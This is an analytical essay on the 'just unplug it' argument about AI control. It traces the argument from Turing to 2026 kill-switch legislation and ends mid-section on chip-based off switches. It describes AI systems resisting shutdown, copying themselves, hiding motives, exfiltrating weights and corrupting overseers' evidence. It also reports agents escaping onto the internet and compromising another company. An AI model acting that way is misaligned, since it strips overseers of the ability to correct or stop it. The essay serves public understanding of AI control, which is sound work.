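# "Just unplug it": how the off-switch argument has shaped public opinion and policy on AI control

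## What "just unplug it" claims

The unplug argument is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses no grave danger, because people could switch it off if it misbehaved. It is a reply to the fear, held by some scientists, philosophers and politicians, that AI systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, by pursuing aims that nobody meant them to have. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) calls the argument "a natural objection" and gives the usual rejoinder that shutting such a system down may be harder than it looks.

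People usually make the argument in one sentence, which hides how much it takes for granted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, find three assumptions in it: that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, that they can trace it to components within their reach, and that they can interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. That is a good start, but it leaves in the background who gets to decide, and whether the system does anything about the decision. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

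- NOTICING: people see the danger in time.
- REACH: people can stop every running copy of the system.
- WILL: someone has both the authority to stop it and the readiness to bear the cost.
- NON-INTERFERENCE: the system does not block the decision to stop it, or influence that decision.
- SUFFICIENCY: stopping the system ends the harm.

The conclusion needs all five to hold. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, and they were independent, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time. But they are not independent. A company that watches its model closely probably also knows where every copy runs, so NOTICING and REACH will tend to hold together. In *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) points out that a capable AI system could corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it. NOTICING and NON-INTERFERENCE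 would then fail together.

The argument needs its premises to hold only where the harm would be grave, so someone who makes it can concede that a chatbot will do some damage before anyone unplugs it. Thorstad similarly narrows the question to circumstances in which a system's actions would lead to existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). This makes a lot of evidence on both sides weaker than it first appears. A model that ignores a shutdown command during a set of maths exercises may still obey one when lives are at stake, and a company that withdraws a chatbot without trouble may be unable to withdraw something much more dangerous.

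### Why it sounds right

The argument holds for nearly every machine people have used. Perez's base case is the red button at the foot of an escalator. The hazard is visible, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it nearly always makes the riders safer. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, specifies that a single human action triggers the stop and that the stop overrides every other function of the machine. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, identifies emergency shutdowns in nuclear power, financial markets and lifts.

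Machines also don't resist being shut down. Perez notes that the law has always had to deal with people who evade stop orders, but has been able to count on the machine itself to stay inert. Managers and engineers were behind the scheme to cheat on emissions tests with Volkswagen's diesel cars. A train keeps moving after its brakes are applied only because of momentum. So a person who says "just unplug it" is generalising from extensive and very consistent experience, some of it with AI. O'Brien and colleagues recall that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up.

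Even on an escalator, a stop button helps only if someone presses it. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, although it worked. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders what the buttons were for, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

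A chemical plant poses a different problem, since stopping it abruptly can cause the explosion or toxic release that the halt was meant to prevent. Trained operators have to shut it down in a fixed order. So NOTICING, WILL and SUFFICIENCY were never automatic, even for old machines. Ordinary machines do satisfy REACH automatically, because they stay in one place, and NON-INTERFERENCE, because they have no way to represent their own off switches. Experience with machines is the poorest guide to AI on these two premises.

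### What "off" means for a model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until a computer loads it and calculates an answer to a user's text, a process called inference. Most users of frontier models, the most capable of their time, never hold the weights. They have hosted access, which means they send text to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and get an answer back. The company runs many copies of the weights at once, often in several data centres. As a result, Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, companies can turn off individual servers, but there is no single plug to pull.

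O'Brien and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "off." A company can pull the model from the market, so that customers lose access. It can cut power to the part of the data centre where the model runs. It can decommission the model, which includes deleting data or physically destroying equipment. Or it can keep the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. Only decommissioning is hard to undo, because the other measures leave the weights on a disk, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can start the model again.

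Sometimes a model's weights are deliberately kept after a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require a company that receives a stop order to preserve the weights, presumably so that investigators can examine them.

Agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, complicate the picture further. They may send emails, run code or move money. Perez explains that the model itself only emits a request, and an ordinary program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, carries it out. That gives people a second place to intervene. They can revoke a key, close an account or cut a connection, and the action fails whatever the model produces. Companies already sell tools for doing this. Axios describes a Salesforce product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent,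 or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials that the agent needs.

But halting an agent leaves its sent messages, completed trades and scheduled tasks in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly sets a demanding standard for agents, called interruptibility. Operators must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop *and reverse* an agent's actions, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Whoever controls the environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. SUFFICIENCY therefore requires separate engineering, and for some actions, such as leaking a secret, no engineering can provide it.

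*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" even more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure humanity could use to halt AI development worldwide. The unplug argument is only about stopping particular systems that misbehave, although some of the tools would be the same.

### Four things called an off switch

Even for a single system, the phrase "off switch" runs four things together.

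A physical means of cutting power is the literal plug, such as a cable, a breaker, or a door to the server room. A shutdown capability is a developer's or operator's technical ability to stop a system, now mostly through software. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, this capability would include stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the system down.

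Shutdown authority is the legal power to order any of this. A separate clause of the bill would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Either capability or authority can exist without the other. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

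Another element is the system's own disposition to comply. On Thorstad's account, a system with this disposition shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request. Researchers call the task of building this disposition into an agent that is otherwise good at its work the shutdown problem.

A system can have one of these without the others. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent complied fully, but the man had no authority to give the orders.

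The plug and the shutdown capability bear on REACH. WILL requires both authority and someone ready to accept the losses from a shutdown. The disposition to comply satisfies most of NON-INTERFERENCE. None of the four establishes NOTICING or SUFFICIENCY, so even a sincere and well-funded promise that "there will be an off switch" leaves at least these two premises unsupported.

The vagueness extends to opinion research. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey report in which 86 per cent of likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, notes that the question named no mechanism. The report does list three layers at which people could build one:

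| Layer | What people control | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Access to the specialised hardware that trains and runs frontier systems | Licences; hardware attestation, in which a chip proves its identity or state electronically |
| Deployed model | The model in service | Revoking access, restricting capabilities, graduated steps short of full shutdown |
| Power and network | The data centre itself | Cutting electricity or connections, physical entry |

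The literal plug is in the bottom row, which the institute calls "the conventional floor". Most of the serious proposals are in higher rows. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats chips as the main place to intervene. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would not run without a valid licence. The think tank concedes that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attackers, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

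### Three cases

A first example is a small model that runs on one laptop and sorts its owner's email. The owner sees when it goes wrong, and there is only one copy. The owner needs nobody's permission to stop it and loses only a convenience, and the program cannot learn that anyone is considering stopping it. Holding down the power button stops it, though unplugging the laptop would not, because it has a battery. All five premises hold, except that switching off does not undo any messages the program has already deleted or sent. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt the argument in general but accept that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure.

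A model that one company serves to the public is harder to unplug. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running.

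REACH held, since Anthropic controlled everyone's access. WILL also held because Anthropic complied, though it objected that a narrow way around the model's safeguards was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 was available again worldwide by July 1. The two sides disagreed on NOTICING, as the government believed it had found a danger and the company thought the finding minor. The episode did not test NON-INTERFERENCE or SUFFICIENCY. Neither Anthropic nor Perez reports any attempt by the models to affect the outcome, and Anthropic knew of no harm that a shutdown could have ended.

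That is evidence for the unplug argument, and its critics should grant it. One qualification is that a company can be able to shut a system down without knowing that it should. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

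Control over a hosted model also depends on whoever hosts it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial service. The good ratings assume a cooperative company and users of low to medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

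An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once enough people have done so, REACH fails, even if the model does not resist. No one has a list of the copies, and the developer cannot remove them from other people's disks. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions they propose would be "largely unenforceable". The developer also no longer sees how people use the model, which weakens NOTICING, and WILL now depends on many owners under many governments. Owners can retrain their copies, and Ansari observes that this removes restrictions built into the model itself, though controls on outside platforms may survive. Even if NON-INTERFERENCE held perfectly and every copy shut down when its owner asked, this would be of little help against an owner who does not want to shut it down.

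That leaves the chips and the power supply. A very large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, and a determined government could find much of it within its own borders. This works less well as models shrink, and Ansari points to capable models that already fit on consumer machines. As in the laptop case, the owner of each copy could switch it off in seconds, but the unplug argument would need every owner to do it.

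## How the argument spread, and how experts answered it

The off switch entered public discussion before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. On May 15, 1951, in a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?", the mathematician Alan Turing asked where humans would stand if machines came to think better than they do. Even if people kept the machines under control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the human species would "feel greatly humbled".

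Turing mentions the switch as a concession within a warning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quotes the passage and comments that Turing did not put much faith in the idea. The passage alone doesn't quite show that, because Turing never considers whether the switch would work. Another Turing lecture from about the same time supports Russell better, because in it Turing expected that the machines would "take control" at some stage.

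Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), gave the first clear reason to doubt the off switch. In *Science* in May 1960, he considered machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that their operators lack the information to intervene in time. He compared the operator to a driver who sees a wall and brakes too late. Anyone who starts one of these machines, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

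Wiener worried that people might not notice a problem in time to stop the machine, which could happen even if the machine didn't resist. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. That is a fair answer to someone who fears a rebellion, but it doesn't address the danger of noticing a problem too late.

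Many people's picture of unplugging an AI probably comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The astronaut Dave Bowman shuts down HAL, his spaceship's computer, by pulling out its memory modules one by one while it pleads with him and then sings more and more slowly. But earlier in the film, Bowman and a crewmate shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, and HAL reads their lips through the window. By the time Bowman reaches the memory modules, HAL has killed the other four members of the crew. REACH holds in the film, because HAL runs in one room on one ship, but NON-INTERFERENCE fails badly.

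### The red button and the power cord

In June 2016 the BBC ran the headline "Google developing kill switch for AI", and other outlets wrote of a "big red button". They were reporting on a theoretical paper, by one researcher at Google's DeepMind laboratory and one at Oxford, about how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid interruptions. Nobody had built a button, and the paper assumed that an operator could stop the agent and examined what the agent would learn from being interrupted. Someone who read only the headline would have been reassured about REACH, although the paper was about NON-INTERFERENCE.

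President Barack Obama made the best-known joke on the subject that October, in a conversation published in *Wired*. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. "You just have to have somebody close to the power cord," Obama said, laughing, according to the transcript. When you see it about to happen, he added, you have to "yank that electricity out of the wall, man".

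It would be unfair to treat this joke as Obama's considered view. Elsewhere in the interview, he said he had told his national security team to worry less, for the time being, about machines taking over and more about hostile people using AI to break into systems, which was a claim about priorities in 2016. Still, the joke has the same structure as the full argument. Ito had just supplied the first premise, that people can see each breakthrough coming, and the conclusion is that somebody can therefore be ready to pull the plug.

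In 2017 Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, published a popular reply in a video on the "stop button problem". Its presenter, Robert Miles, imagines a robot that has a stop button and a single goal, making a cup of tea. When a small child is in the robot's path and the owner lunges for the button, the robot fends the owner off because it can't make tea once it is switched off. If the designer then gives the robot as much reward for the button being pressed as for making tea, the robot immediately presses the button itself because that is quicker.

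The video's example challenges NON-INTERFERENCE without assuming superintelligence or malice, which is probably why it works so well on people new to the subject. It does assume a robot that pursues only one goal, understands what its button does, and can hold off an adult. A person who says "just unplug it" about a chatbot may reasonably deny that the chatbot meets any of these conditions.

### What the sceptics were claiming

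By October 2019, Russell thought that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to warnings about superintelligence. He was well placed to judge, but this was his impression from articles and conferences, and he gave no count. It still suggests that researchers as well as laypeople made this mistake.

Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect itself. It will do this because it would fail at its objective if somebody turned it off, not because it wishes to live. *Human Compatible*, the book from which Russell adapted the article, makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Switching off a superintelligent machine, he writes, would be like beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

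The comparison is partly right. Knowing what would win is different from being able to do it against a better player, and the word "just" hides that difference. But AlphaGo was superhuman only at Go. Anyone with access to its computers could have ended the match by cutting the power, and the program could not even represent that possibility. Russell's reply requires a machine that is superhuman at preventing people from switching it off. He limits his claim to "a superintelligent entity", so he is consistent, but he doesn't contradict someone who says that people can switch off the AI of 2019. Much of the public disagreement is similar, with one side talking about systems that exist and the other about systems that may exist in the future.

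The two most famous sceptics in Russell's article gave reasons to expect NON-INTERFERENCE to hold, rather than arguing that people could unplug a machine. Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist, wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, saw no reason for AI systems to have self-preservation instincts unless people built them in. Both statements resemble Samuel's remark that a machine has no will. Russell disagrees with LeCun that self-preservation has to be built in. He argues that it comes with the pursuit of goals, because staying switched on helps with almost any objective.

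The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a subtler objection. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for the people who had assigned them. By this reasoning, a machine able to outwit its operators would also understand that they wanted it to stop. Russell accepts that it might. But if its objective leaves out what people want, knowing their wishes gives the machine no reason to follow them.

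Pinker also argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of the serious risks. This argument relies on NOTICING and WILL, the premises that depend on people. Russell cites Chernobyl and Fukushima as counterexamples, and adds that a working safety culture consists of people who identify possible failures and find ways to prevent them. That is a good reply to Pinker's complaint that it is inappropriate to call attention to the risks, but a weaker reply to his prediction, because Pinker could count Russell's warnings as part of that safety culture.

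Public interest in AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT, and the argument came back in blunter language. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in April 2023, answers the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the sceptic Michael Shermer and the economics writer Noah Smith under the heading "Just turn the computer off, bro". The slogan is the essay's own wording, not a quotation from any of the three. The essay attributes to them the broader objection that AI systems are merely computer programs, and that in everyday experience computers don't end worlds.

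According to a reader who commented below the essay, Aaronson's point was even narrower. He had asked for a specific account of how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, the next models expected from OpenAI, would kill everyone. Both models came out in 2025 and did not cause such a catastrophe, so Aaronson was right about the question he had asked, but his critic was answering a question about machines far beyond human ability.

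The essay replies with a story. A company lets an AI system it does not really understand advise it on how to spend its resources and train its models. The system persuades the company to keep it secret, hacks the company's competitors, and installs copies of itself there. Some organisations become alarmed and shut their AI advisers down, and they fall behind those that keep theirs. Later, robots run most of the economy, and the screens that human experts watch show false information, as the Stuxnet computer worm gave false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site.

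Almost every premise fails somewhere in this story. REACH fails because of the secret copies, and NOTICING because of the false screens. The most useful step is the one in which organisations shut their systems down and fall behind as a result. It shows how WILL can fail, since a machine doesn't have to guard its switch if its owners would lose too much by pressing it, and most popular rebuttals leave that premise out.

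The story is much weaker as evidence, because everything in it depends on starting with a superhuman system that already wants to disempower humanity. One reader objected that the essay concedes the main point, since the harm comes through factories, drones and laboratories. If people keep control of those, the reader argued, a set of numbers on a computer cannot kill anyone, however intelligent it is. This is a stronger case for the sceptics than "turn the computer off", because it doesn't require finding the computer. But it assumes that people will recognise the dangerous equipment in advance and that nobody will hand it over for profit.

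### Two later rebuttals

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought the case against unplugging to a much larger readership. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. They argue that a system that can plan has every reason to behave well while its developers can still stop it, and to act against them only once they can't. In the book's scenario, a fictional AI called Sable gets its own weights out of the company that made it and runs on computers the company doesn't control.

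If events went this way, NOTICING and REACH would fail together, because the first clear sign of danger would come when unplugging the system no longer worked. The scenario is meant as an illustration, not a forecast of the details. A skeptic could reply that real systems might give themselves away long before they were good at hiding, and that a clumsy attempt would warn the developers who caught it. The disagreement is partly about how smoothly such abilities would develop, which the scenario can't settle.

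The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a much shorter reply in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, a question-and-answer page about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He argues that any competent agent with goals will seek power and resources and try to avoid being turned off, so it may copy itself or lie. This repeats the earlier attack on NON-INTERFERENCE. He adds that even today's systems have, in some circumstances, behaved deceptively and tried to avoid shutdown.

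The other argument is more original. Aguirre writes that people may someday be no more able to turn off their AI systems than they are to turn off social media or the internet. The obstacle here is mostly a lack of WILL rather than REACH. The internet has no central plug, but governments have cut whole countries off from it, and any country could ban social media tomorrow. Governments mostly hold back because too many people would object and too much else would stop working. Even a harmless AI system can become impossible to switch off in this sense, because being useful makes people depend on it and weakens their WILL to turn it off.

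### From reassurance to demand

In the 2020s, public figures began to talk about unplugging AI in a different tone. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told ABC's *This Week* in December 2024 that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". The host, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether such a system might be able to counter the attempt. Schmidt said that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, metaphorically.

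Obama had joked about having a person by the power cord to explain why nobody needed to worry yet, whereas Schmidt wanted a person there because he was worried. Schmidt also named self-improvement as the trigger, which is more specific than promising to unplug a system "if it misbehaves." Stephanopoulos had raised the issue of NON-INTERFERENCE, whether the system would prevent people from unplugging it. Schmidt repeated that a plug was needed but didn't explain why it would work.

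In an interview taped on April 14, 2026, and broadcast the next day, Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business brought up with Donald Trump reports that the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had called in the major banks over Mythos, an Anthropic model. Chiacu and Heavey (2026) reported in *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* that cybersecurity experts had warned that week that the model could supercharge complex attacks.

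The wording of this exchange matters because so much grew out of it. In Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026), Bartiromo asked whether government should have some safeguards, and then whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". Trump answered "There should be" and moved on in the same sentence to America's lead over China. His answer most naturally fits the question about a kill switch, but it was very short and concerned some agents, in an exchange about hackers and banks. He had just told her that the threat to the banking system was "not systemic" and that "we'll work it out".

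The Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) appeared the day after the broadcast. The institute campaigns against building superhuman AI, and its president, Aguirre, explains on his own page why people may be unable to turn AGI off. He said Trump was "exactly right" that advanced AI needs a robust off switch so that humans never lose control, though Trump had not mentioned robustness or humanity losing control. Aguirre was using three words from the president to advance his cause, which was sensible lobbying.

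Aguirre's two positions are consistent. He wants somebody to build an off switch because he denies that one will be there by default. The Future of Life Institute statement calls for building it into the hardware, because software safeguards alone won't hold against systems that are nearly superhuman at finding flaws in software. Aguirre compares this to the features that let owners shut down a stolen iPhone remotely, and says that the institute has made prototypes. The comparison shows that the mechanism is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism would survive an attack by the kind of system he describes. Also, the owner of a stolen phone always wants it to stop working, while the owner of a data centre full of profitable AI may not want to shut it down.

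After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, calls for an off-switch moved into proposed legislation. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported on Representative Lieu's proposal and noted that a clever model may know that people might switch it off, and may copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. The standard rebuttal of the unplug argument had thus become a warning to the people who wanted a switch. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a BBC report reposted by Lieu's office, quotes an interviewee who complained that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". DW explained that "kill switch" was a figure of speech, since the bill involved no physical switch and companies would disable or throttle a number of technical processes.

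Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, then used the original argument, that people can switch AI off, against the new demand for kill switches. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he told NBC News "we're not yet at the point" where AI systems seize computers on their own and nobody can shut them down. He added that the discussion of kill switches "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". He wanted policymakers to require monitoring instead.

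Gates's "not yet" limits his claim to current systems, and Russell's 2019 article lists him among the people who had raised concerns about AI. Still, his tone makes it easy for critics to read the remark as complacent. The events of 2026 mostly support him. OpenAI's agents did get into computers they should not have been in, which counts against the first half of his sentence, but people were able to stop them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June also worked. The failure in July was in noticing the problem, and the remedy for that is monitoring.

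His argument is weaker as a case against a shutdown rule. A company that can stop its models today isn't obliged to keep that ability as it builds more complicated systems, and a law passed after the ability was lost would come too late. Monitoring also achieves little unless somebody can act on the results. Gates asked for monitoring, and the bill's supporters asked for the ability to shut systems down. The off-switch argument depends on both, and a legislature could require both.

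### "A little gear"

Trump was again reassuring in his best-known remark on the subject, which he made in an interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News. Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026) dates the interview to September 2. Washington Examiner's *Trump warns of ‘disaster’ in Britain* places it on the channel's *The Late Show Live* on a Thursday, which would make the broadcast September 3. The interview was mostly about immigration, energy and Iran, but about 28 minutes in, Turner raised what she called the worst-case scenario, in which the machinery thinks for itself and could turn against humanity, and asked whether there were guardrails.

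"It's going to be fine," Trump said. He then added, according to Roll Call, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear." He acted out someone saying "I really don't like that robot" and the robot stopping. He predicted that robots would be big and that people would do much better because of them, and he compared the worry to old predictions that television would put the movies out of business.

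Later reports worded the line differently, though its meaning stayed the same. *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026), from Raw Story, a site hostile to Trump, has "a little gear, boom" and a second complaint about the robot. Axios printed a condensed version that also includes the "boom", which Roll Call's transcript lacks. The date matters somewhat because both reports set the remark beside a wave of warnings from AI researchers. Axios places the warnings by Anthropic's researchers in the week of September 10, about a week after Trump spoke, so he was not dismissing those warnings.

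He was clearly playing with the image, but he seems to have meant the reassurance. Taken at face value, his remark is the broadest version of the unplug argument from any of these speakers. Gates said "not yet" and Aaronson asked about two particular models, while Trump said "always" in answer to a question about machines that had already turned on people. He also said "we'll have" a gear, referring to a future device that nobody has described. Axios generously took him to be hinting at the shutdown tools that companies were working on, and reported in the same article that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

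In a rebuttal reported by Raw Story, the commentator David Pakman said that Trump's answer would be funny if it were about a robot vacuum cleaner, but that a president was describing how humanity would keep control of potentially superhuman AI. Pakman mostly criticized Trump's ignorance and overconfidence and never explained why the gear would fail, but the reason is implicit in his comparison. A robot vacuum, like an escalator, automatically satisfies REACH and NON-INTERFERENCE, and Trump's robot is the same sort of thing, a single visible machine that someone takes a dislike to. Pakman conceded that AI companies asking for stronger safeguards could be acting out of self-interest.

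Within two weeks Trump had stopped relying on the gear. Nair (2026), in *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*, reports that Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live panel discussion and called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax". He also warned that slowing down could benefit China. This differs from the argument he gave Turner, since if the danger is a hoax there is nothing to switch off, and it is hard to reconcile with "There should be". That same month the Senate blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Giella reports would have required developers to install a means for people to shut their systems down in an emergency.

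## Whether people could stop a running system in time

Most popular replies to the unplug argument are about a machine that protects its own switch. But the other four premises can fail even if the machine doesn't resist being switched off. There is also more evidence about them, because people have long been stopping complicated systems, or failing to stop them.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

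A system is hard to unplug if it gains power quickly, if its effects are hard to see, if it has backups, if people depend on it, if somebody defends it, or if it spreads. Any one of these may be enough, and none requires the system to have a motive.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, when faulty software flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The firm owned the computers and wanted to stop the losses, but its engineers spent most of that time working out what was wrong, and one attempted repair made things worse. People fear an AI equivalent in which a system helps to build its own successor and each improvement arrives sooner than the last, though nobody knows how fast that would go.

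Slow dangers can be just as hard to stop if nobody notices them. Chlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, were on sale for some forty years before two chemists worked out in 1974 that they would destroy the ozone layer. An AI model's harmful tendencies could also stay hidden, because researchers cannot yet read a large network's aims from its weights. A model's behavior in familiar situations doesn't prove how it will behave in new ones.

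If somebody cuts the mains supply to a data centre, batteries and then diesel generators take over. Engineers add backups like these because they try to remove every single point of failure from an important service. An off switch conflicts with that aim, because it is a single point from which someone can deliberately stop the whole service.

Shutting down a system that people depend on harms them, even when it is technically easy. The US government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008 because its collapse could have brought down much of the financial system. Everyone who would lose from a shutdown has a reason to oppose it, so it becomes less clear who "we" are in "we could just unplug it". People may depend on AI emotionally as well as economically, since some treat chatbots as friends or partners. Dependence is probably the property that will matter soonest.

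Lawyers and publicists are a more common means of defence than weapons. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and kept selling cigarettes. The owner of a profitable AI system could defend it in the same way, without any help from the system.

To stop a running system in time, people have to notice the problem, reach every copy of the system and be willing to shut it down. They are less likely to notice the problem if the system acts quickly or out of sight, and less able to reach every copy if it has backups or has spread to other machines. They may also be less willing to shut it down if they depend on it or if it is defended. Even a successful shutdown may not end the harm. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the layer is still recovering.

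### Worms and data centres

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can be hard to remove once they have spread. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used, and still infected millions of Windows computers. A coalition of companies blocked web addresses through which its makers could have sent it commands, but nobody managed to remove it from every machine, and security firms were still finding it ten years later. Conficker had no intelligence, so a capable AI system would probably be even harder to remove.

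The comparison is limited because Conficker was far smaller than a large AI model. It took up tens of kilobytes and could run unnoticed on an office computer. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about a terabyte even at one byte each, which is more than ten million times as much. It also needs a server full of specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. Somebody could split it across many ordinary computers, but producing each word would then require sending data through a chain of them over slow connections.

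*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a study for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer argues that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power by breaking into scattered devices, while the people pursuing it could use whole data centres.

The scarcity of hardware limits the places investigators have to search, though they still have to know there is something to search for. This advantage may not last, since capable models already fit on consumer machines, as Ansari observed. A system with stolen money or passwords might also rent servers from a cloud company, where it would look like any other customer.

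### Last resorts

Vermeer mainly examines what the US government could do if a dangerous system had already spread around the world and the usual ways of shutting it down had failed. The study considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global effect, so it leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, which is what most people mean by unplugging.

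The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, and damaging it might cut off the AI's power, but would also cripple the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

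Shutting down the internet sounds milder. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
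- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in US territory. That makes this the more practical target. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry on.

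Any of these would also disrupt banking, public safety, industrial control systems and military communications. If the shutdown worked, it would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the search for the remaining copies without the internet.

The last option is to fight the AI with other software. One program could copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue system. Another could search for copies of the system and delete them. Vermeer considers software more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. The program that deletes copies might need as much independence as the rogue system to succeed, and people could then lose control of it too.

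These conclusions are bleak partly because Vermeer assumes an AI that can keep running without human maintenance, which no current system could do for long, and a government that has prepared nothing with its allies. With advance planning, many countries could coordinate local shutdowns, and Vermeer recommends that kind of preparation. The study offers little support for the view that unplugging can wait until the danger is obvious.

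### Off switches built into chips

If the emergency options are this poor, it makes sense to install a better one in advance, which is the idea behind the chip proposals from the Center for a New American Security and the Future of Life Institute. Perez also cites James Petrie's 2025 design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

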